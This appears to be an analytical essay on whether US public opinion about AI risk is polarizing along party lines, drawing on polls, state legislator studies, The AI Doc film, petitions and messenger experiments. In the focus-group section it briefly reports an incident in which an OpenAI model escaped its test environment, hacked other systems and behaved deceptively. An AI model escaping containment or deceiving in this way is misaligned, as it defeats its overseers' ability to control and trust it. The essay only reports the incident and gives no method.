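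Republican leaders' support for AI is a more likely explanation, because it would account for Republicans gaining confidence in AI companies while Democrats lost it. In Axios and Harris's yearly survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher with Republicans than with Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, The Washington Times reports. Nvidia, Meta and X also became more popular with Republicans relative to Democrats.

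Opinion on data centers is the strongest evidence against that explanation. Between winter and summer 2026, while the administration was promoting AI infrastructure, the share of Republicans who opposed a new data center in their area rose from 39 to 54 percent. Chance could account for about 8 of those 15 points. Republican voters evidently don't follow their leaders on every AI issue, at least when it might affect their own electricity bills.

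Attitudes to Trump are the easiest explanation for why the largest change was on the question about government. From 2024 to 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points, while the Republican share fell by 9. Trump replaced Joe Biden during that time, so people's answers may have depended on who was president. Anderson and Bishop report that by March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI (54 percent) than the United States (36 percent). Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and 33 percent trusted the EU.

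Dislike of Trump could also make Democrats more worried about AI itself, because he is associated with the industry. This would resemble the backlash people attribute to Gore, except that Democrats would be reacting against a Republican and their worry would grow. Nicholson found that kind of reaction when he attached George W. Bush's name to a policy. Anthropic, which clashed with Trump, had a partisan gap of only 1 point in the reputation survey, which fits this explanation. But 2026 was its first year in the survey, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

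Trump can't be the whole explanation, because the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI had already risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, while Biden was president. The best reading of the polls is that Democrats' worry has been growing since before Trump returned, that his return reversed which party has more confidence in government, and that Republican leaders have made some Republicans more comfortable with AI companies. Polls can't cleanly separate these influences, but an experiment like Nicholson's could, by attaching Trump's name to an AI policy.

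If Republicans' relative calm about AI depends on confidence in Trump, it should weaken as that confidence does, so his standing may provide a rough test. In late November 2026, 77 percent of Republican voters and 15 percent of Democratic voters approved of his performance, according to The Harris Poll and HarrisX (2026). But the share of Republicans who thought the country was on the right track had dropped from 74 percent in January to 56 percent.

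### Four triggers in state legislatures

Voters take cues from politicians, who had to form views on AI before their parties had a position. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies how state legislators formed those views. The researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also traced the debates over four AI regulations that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They name four potential triggers of partisan division: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

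The survey asked legislators whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or easy to deal with, and 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called them a major concern. But only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans replied, so chance could hide or create a difference of up to 16 points between the parties. The response rate was 2 percent, and the legislators who answered may have been unusually interested in AI.

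In 2019, Idaho's legislature debated a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Its Republican sponsor and other supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and fellow legislators objected. The supporters then argued instead that nobody could see how the software reached its scores, and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The legislature passed the revised bill unanimously. Jacobson and her colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily on a problem that seems new, such as software nobody can inspect, than on one the parties already fight over, such as racial discrimination.

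The 2026 polls fit that conclusion. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment, an issue the parties had argued about for decades. They were only 9 points more likely to expect harm to privacy or to children's safety online. AP-NORC found little difference between the parties on loss of human control, which is also a new kind of problem.

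The legislators disagreed more about policy tools than about the problems. Formal government regulation was preferred by 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans. In 2019 Illinois passed a bipartisan law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required employers to report applicants' race, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions. A warning about AI risk might similarly win agreement until someone proposes a remedy. Requiring companies to publish their safety tests resembles the 2019 law, while requiring them to get permission before releasing a model would be much more demanding.

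The policy area matters because each has its own lobbyists and party positions. Jacobson and her colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when advocates try to place a new issue in whichever area gives them the best chance of success. The researchers think advocates have fewer opportunities to do this as AI becomes attached to areas where the parties already have fixed positions.

The remaining trigger, who takes part, is the closest to a messenger effect. In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, ten insurance associations were among the witnesses who opposed it or asked for major changes, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools, and it passed with votes from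 some Republicans, including some who had opposed the insurance bill. The academics may have helped, since Republican legislators in the survey were as willing as Democrats to consult academics on AI's ethical implications. But the second bill restricted government agencies rather than private insurers, which could have won over the same Republicans regardless of who testified.

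## AI risk spokespeople and the identities that could attach to the issue

Few voters in Colorado could have named the academics who testified there, and most Americans know just as little about the people who warn of AI risk. Gore, by contrast, appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007, and nearly everyone knew his party. Few Republican leaders vouched for the science alongside him, and his opponents used his house and travel as arguments against his cause. A spokesperson for AI risk would repel people as Gore may have done only if some of these things were also true of them.

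### Famous partisans and little-known experts

Merkley and Stecula could measure Gore's prominence by counting news stories. There is no similar count for AI, so the best guide is how many Americans recognize a spokesperson's name. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,000 adults about Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who regularly warns about the technology his company sells. Half were not familiar with him, and another 24 percent had no opinion. Twelve percent viewed him favorably and 13 percent unfavorably. In 2006, by contrast, 48 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of Gore, and 75 percent of Republicans had an unfavorable one.

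Polls on the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are hard to find, perhaps because pollsters doubt that enough people know them. Both received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. Both worked mainly in Canada and neither has sought office in the United States, so a Republican who hears one of them has no obvious party to react against.

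Such scientists start with some trust. In autumn 2025, a polling firm asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust for guidance on AI safety. University researchers were among the most trusted sources, along with international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). One respondent in five trusted nobody. Those who knew least about what AI can do, a group that leaned Republican, trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

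AI scientists are rated lower than other scientists, though. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes a study in which they averaged 2.33 on a five-point scale in 2025, while climate scientists averaged 2.99. But people's ideology explained only 2 to 7 percent of the variation in their views of AI scientists, compared with 31 percent for climate scientists. "AI scientists" presumably also includes people who build the products, so distrust of the companies may have lowered the score. Hinton and Bengio might be rated above the average, or might be trusted less because the public groups them with the people they criticize.

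A scientist can also take on a political identity by volunteering political opinions. Hinton made several political digs in a conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders, who kept steering him back to AI. Sanders may well have agreed with the digs, but Hinton was more useful to him as a Nobel laureate than as another critic of Republicans.

Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for years while running an AI company, xAI, most resembles Gore in fame and divisiveness. In January 2026, 38 percent of Americans viewed Musk favorably, 58 percent viewed him unfavorably and 3 percent had never heard of him, according to Pew Research Center (2026). An undated poll by EMI-RS found that 62 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats viewed him favorably. That 46-point gap is close to Gore's 50-point gap in June 2006, with the parties reversed. AI risk did not become mainly Musk's issue, perhaps because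 he is known for so much else. If it had, it might have repelled Democrats.

Among politicians, Sanders comes closest to Gore's position. He has twice run for the Democratic presidential nomination, and his warnings about AI fit the case he has made against billionaires for decades. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, in February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A conservative who hears Sanders warn of extinction may suspect him of using a new argument for old policies, as many suspected Gore of doing with his carbon tax.

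Republicans can also hear warnings about AI from their own side. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has said that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth." Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first term, attacks the AI companies on his podcast. A column in the conservative outlet The Blaze said that the industry had "earned the people's distrust", and the outlet's *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason* cites an NBC poll in which 26 percent of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46 percent felt negative.

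Gore had few allies like Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon. In Benegal and Scruggs's experiment, fellow Republicans persuaded Republicans most about climate science, which suggests that Hawley's criticism of AI could matter more to them than another warning from Bernie Sanders. But Hawley and Bannon often talk about jobs, children and the power of AI companies, and a listener could agree with all of that without worrying about losing control of AI.

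Gore has started discussing AI in public, as he did in an interview during New York Climate Week in September 2026, where the host introduced him as "the original climate influencer", according to Heatmap News' *Transcript* (2026). If he became a regular voice on AI risk, Republicans would recognize the party cue at once, which they wouldn't with Hinton or Amodei.

Amodei's critics attack his motives more than his party. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor then advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would hold back its competitors. Like the criticism of Gore's electricity bill, the charge is about the speaker's conduct and has no bearing on whether the danger is real. But Amodei is easier to attack on self-interest, because he stands to make far more money from AI than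 Gore could from a slide show. The charge has not hurt Anthropic's reputation much. The company ranked 15th among the 100 most visible brands in a 2026 survey, and Axios (2026) notes that AI companies with smaller partisan gaps generally scored better.

### "Doomer" and "effective altruist"

Opponents don't need a famous individual to attack if a label can cover everyone who makes the argument. The most common is "doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. It is usually an insult, and people with very different politics use it. RedState, a conservative site, called *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about the risks and promise of AI, an "AI Doomer Doc". Emily Bender, a linguist who thinks both the fears and the promises about AI are overblown, and her coauthor Decca Muldowney called the same film hype of the "doomer-booster variety".

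The word suggests that the speaker is unbalanced, which could put off listeners in both parties without widening the partisan gap. The word isn't associated with either party, so it doesn't lead Republicans to see AI risk as a Democratic cause.

In the RedState article *What Are the Odds?*, however, Becker (2026) also raised a political suspicion by drawing attention to the film's arrival on Netflix just as a "kill switch" bill reached the Senate. The article's tags included "AI propaganda" and "Barack Obama". The bill's sponsor was a Republican senator, but that evidently didn't stop a conservative writer from treating AI warnings as suspect.

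Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good possible through quantitative reasoning. It supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety research, and many leading figures in the field still speak at its conferences and share its donors. Its politics are hard to place. According to Transformer, a former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Most people elsewhere have never heard of them. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, said people usually respond, "Who are you guys?"

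The label's obscurity protects the issue for now, but it also lets opponents define the movement for people who know nothing about it. They could point to the movement's best-known donor, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. They could also point out that some of the people most worried about AI went on to found or join the companies building it. Daniel Filan, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, compared this to people who were very concerned about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

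In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on a forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had parted ways with its new public engagement director, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of Sherman saying on a podcast that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to "burn them down", meaning the labs. He said he regretted the words. Anyone who wants to portray people worried about AI as dangerous can point to the arrest, which is a more serious matter than the electricity bill Gore's critics used against him.

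### A film with more than forty speakers

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* has often been the obvious film to compare with Gore's. Both films have a central character. In *The AI Doc*, he is the codirector, Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. Unlike Gore, Roher had never run for president, and few viewers would have known how he votes.

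Roher and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, drew on many people instead of asking the audience to trust a single expert. Their team talked to about 140 people before filming interviews with more than 40 (Silverstein, 2026, *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*). The interviewees range from Yudkowsky, who advises against having children, to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who expects AI to give people extraordinary powers. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also appear (Liedtke, 2026, *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk*). Amodei tells Roher, "You can't step in front of the train and stop it." Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, declined to take part.

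*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on March 27, 2026, and took $1,271,825 in two weeks, according to The Numbers. If tickets cost about $12 on average, it sold roughly 106,000, or one for every 35 that Gore's film sold. Each cinema would have sold an average of about 70 tickets over the three-day opening weekend.

Cinema sales understate the audience, as they did for Gore. *The AI Doc* was available to watch at home within three weeks of its opening and reached Netflix on September 15. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose founders appear in the film, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That is the number of people with access to the film. A poll question like the one KFF asked in 2007 would show how many have watched it and which party they belong to.

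The reviews differed from Gore's. Critics praised the film's energy and its access to important people, according to Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, and complained mostly that Roher didn't challenge them. One called the result "toothless". Bender, one of the interviewees, agreed to take part because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience. Muldowney and Bender (2026) say in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* that he instead talks first to the doomers and then, when his wife asks him to find some hope, to the boosters.

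Because the film has many speakers, opponents cannot discredit it by attacking a single presenter. But a viewer who hears one expert say that AI will kill everyone, and another say that now is the best time in history to have a child, has to choose between them with no good way of judging either. Zaller's theory suggests that viewers will look for cues, and if the film gives none about party, they may take them from whoever recommends or attacks it.

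The promoters of *The AI Doc* (2026) have given AI risk some partisan associations. In October 2026, Roher and Tristan Harris, a cofounder of the Center for Humane Technology, discussed the film on the news program *Democracy Now!*. Although the program leans left, Harris's argument was not partisan. He argued that the race between companies and countries would change once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighed each side's fear of losing to the other. One appearance is weak evidence about the whole publicity campaign, and it matters more whether conservative programs that reach far more Republicans carry the same interview.

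Harris's organization also uses the film to recruit for a campaign with seven policy principles, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*. Gore did much the same through his own nonprofit. Research on solution aversion suggests that viewers who dislike the principles may become less willing to accept that the problem is real.

No study of the film's effect on viewers seems to have appeared yet. The closest evidence is a survey of people who attended a talk and a debate about Yudkowsky and Soares's book at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked 89 people the same questions before and after. Afterwards, the median participant put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development at 70 percent. The participants had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they resemble Howell's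 climate film audience more than they resemble the public, and the survey had no comparison group of people who did not attend.

The September polls can't show whether the film contributed to the partisan gap. Democrats were much more worried about AI than Republicans in the month the film reached Netflix, but Annenberg had found a similar gap on regulation before the film reached ordinary cinemas.

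### Statements signed by people who disagree

Petitions are another way to avoid having a single spokesperson. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but so did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

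In Bryson Gillette's survey, carried out for the institute just before, 64 percent of adults already thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled. Just 16 percent wanted companies to develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible. That minority leaned Republican (47 percent) and was disproportionately young and male.

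Bannon and Rice signing the same statement is more like Gingrich and Pelosi appearing together in an advertisement than like Gore presenting alone. Merkley and Stecula found that a cue of consensus did not divide the parties on climate, which is some reason to think joint appeals work. But Gingrich withdrew once his own side complained, and signing a statement commits a person to even less than appearing in an advertisement does. Bannon would risk little by signing a statement that no Republican leader had to vote on. A bill would be a harder test, because Trump's view of it would be a stronger cue to most Republicans than Bannon's.

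The statement of November 18, 2026 drew signers from both sides of a different dispute, over how fast to develop AI. Organized by the Center for AI Safety, it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. Among the signers were the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

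Supporters of the October statement had to agree about a technology despite their different politics. The November statement required people with different views of the technology to agree about a company, Anthropic. That is easier, because they can dislike it for opposite reasons. A safety researcher may think Anthropic moves too fast, while an accelerationist may resent its calls for regulation.

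The critics who said that Gore didn't live as he preached were mostly people who opposed his cause, whereas the complaint against Anthropic came partly from people who share Amodei's fears. This could keep the issue from being tied to Amodei, since a Republican who distrusts him can find plenty of worried scientists who distrust him too. But the public could also conclude that even people worried about AI can't agree on whom to believe.

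### Experiments that vary the speaker

A randomized experiment in 2025 tested whether it matters if a scientist or a journalist delivers a message about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four read a short text saying that AI was good or bad for the environment, attributed either to a scientist or to news media, and the fifth read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5.

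Change in belief that AI will be good for the environment, in points, from Brodeur and colleagues:

| Message | From a scientist | From news media |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI is bad for the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the messages had a large effect, while the messenger had almost none. The researchers measured about 14 outcomes for each of the two messages, and the messenger made a statistically detectable difference to only one of them, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With that many comparisons, chance alone should produce one or two such results.

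This doesn't show that messengers are unimportant for AI. The journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the scientists' authority, and neither speaker was associated with a political party. Comparing Hinton with Sanders would be closer to Gore's case. The topic was also electricity use and emissions, on which people may have had few firm opinions.

In a side result relevant to AI risk, people who had read that AI was bad for the environment also became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, by 10.5 points. A message about one harm can evidently make people more worried about others. Advocates who want to start with data centers and jobs could take some encouragement from this, though the text didn't mention extinction and participants answered right after reading it.

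Focus groups held in summer 2026 come closer to showing a partisan divide over AI risk spokespeople. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its claims about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

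That is odd if party loyalty explains most reactions to messengers, because Musk is popular with Republicans and unpopular with Democrats. Perhaps conservatives discounted all three as businessmen promoting their products, or perhaps Altman and Amodei offset whatever Musk added. It's impossible to tell from these groups which explanation is right, because participants heard the three names together.

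For the August groups, Engagious removed the warnings and described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The incident is named after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had thought the warnings were scaremongering now found the danger plausible.

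Engagious also changed other parts of the script, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledging that the subject sounds like science fiction. The published findings don't include a sample size. Leaving out the executives may therefore have contributed less to the improvement than it seems. Still, the result suggests a way around the problem of messengers, which is to base the case on an event, so that listeners have less need to decide whether they trust the person describing it.

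The conservatives in these groups disliked the idea of "more regulation" but would grudgingly accept specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems and a required off switch. In July, people had supported six such measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for the public, advocates may be able to get some of the policies they want without winning the argument about extinction.

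Toscano and Stone (2026) report a much larger survey in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Both work for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws.

Percentage of voters agreeing with each unattributed statement, from Toscano and Stone:

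| Speaker (not shown to respondents) | Gist of the statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60 |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and serves an elite | 44 |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve lives | 38 |
| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35 |
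| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32 |

The pope led partly because his statement called for moral discernment, which hardly anyone opposes. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley's harsh statement about AI without knowing that a Republican senator had made it. Nobody knows how many Democrats would still have agreed, or how many more Republicans would have, if his name had been on it.

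Researchers could answer that at little cost with the same survey. If half of the respondents saw each quotation with its author's name and half saw it without, any difference between their responses would be a messenger effect. Researchers would need about 400 Republicans in each half to reliably detect a 10-point difference among them, and a sample of 6,200 should contain more than enough.

In another part of their survey, Toscano and Stone described a congressional candidate with a position on AI, randomly made the candidate a Democrat or a Republican, and asked whether the position would make people more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump's and Harris's voters both favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana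 strongly disliked them. This experiment tests whether a cause can help a politician, not whether a politician can hurt a cause, which is the question about Gore. Its results suggest that a Republican could take up AI regulation without the punishment Inglis suffered over climate, at least if the subject is children, though Toscano and Stone warn that people are poor at predicting their own votes.

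### Staying out of politics or choosing a side

People who campaign on AI risk have drawn opposite lessons from climate change. One group argues that researchers who warn about AI should say nothing in public about immigration, the Middle East or any other dispute that the cause doesn't require them to enter. Regulation, export controls and treaties are unavoidably political, but in its view, taking sides on other issues makes people who disagree stop listening and gives opponents a reason to dismiss every colleague who makes the same warning. The group also wants champions in both parties and a reason to care that suits each, such as the power of big companies for the left and competition with China for the right.

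Nicholson's experiment supports part of this advice, because names pushed the other party's voters away even when their own side supported the policy. But staying silent has limits, because people are good at guessing a speaker's politics from small signs, and a researcher who carefully avoids every subject but one may look evasive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many Americans came to see public health experts as partisan even though most had spoken only about health. Some critics of silence would rather experts state their political views openly and keep them clearly separate from their expertise.

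The other group thinks that AI safety has been too quiet and too isolated. Seventeen experts in the field were surveyed, and their main complaints about it included "being too insular", according to Transformer. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that people worried about AI will never match the industry's money unless they join constituencies that already have power. On this view, people worried about jobs, surveillance and their children will protest in large numbers, and politicians such as Sanders know how to reach them.

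The Engagious groups offer some support for McCoy's view, since a message that began with present harms and ended with future catastrophe worked for both liberals and conservatives. The view also fits the public's priorities. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks that AI safety's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could lose both. The demands that draw crowds, such as stopping data centers, may do little about catastrophic risk. A coalition might also get its law passed but give up the part about extinction during the negotiations.

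Joining the left in particular poses a further difficulty, because many AI critics on the left think the technology is overhyped, as Bender does, while people who fear extinction think it is more powerful than the public realizes. Both groups can oppose the same data center, but people who think superintelligence is just marketing would see little sense in a law to control it.

The case for accepting partisan champions is strongest where one party can pass a law alone, as it can in many states. In Congress, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and until January 2029 they also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A federal AI law will therefore need Republican votes, which Sanders can't win alone. A champion can still put a bill on the agenda and force others to take a position. Gore's generation of climate advocates got that far in 2008 and 2009.

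American climate policy offers evidence for both groups. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in the country's history, without any Republican votes, but Republicans cut back many of its tax credits three years later. Democrats used a procedure for tax and spending bills that avoids the Senate's 60-vote requirement, and rules about how companies train AI models would probably not qualify for it.

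### Whether climate is the right comparison

Some people in AI safety think the comparison with climate is a poor guide. They point out that climate policy advanced in many countries while Americans were arguing about Gore. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. Britain's Parliament set a legally binding long-term target for cutting emissions in 2008, with almost no votes against. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015. If the American divide did not stop any of this, a similar divide over AI might matter less than advocates fear.

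The objection is reasonable for climate but applies poorly to AI. A country that cuts its own emissions reduces the world's total by that amount, whatever Americans do. But most of the leading AI companies are American, so a country without one can't reduce the risk much by restricting its own companies. Other governments do have some influence, because they can set conditions for selling AI in their markets, and the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines made in the Netherlands. Even so, it is hard to see how the world could control the most powerful AI systems against the wishes of the United States.

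Cost also affects how much public division matters. Solar panels and batteries became so cheap that Texas, a Republican state, built huge numbers of them for reasons that had little to do with climate change. If making AI safe is also cheap, companies may do it whatever voters think. If it is expensive or means giving up a lead over competitors, governments will have to force companies to do it, and a public divided as it is over climate change will make that harder.

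Another objection is that Americans may not divide over AI the way they did over climate. On climate, people disagreed about regulation, and that split matched the parties well. On AI, the split could instead be between people who want the United States to win an AI race and people who want countries to agree to slow down, and each party contains both. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits Americans imposed on themselves, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.
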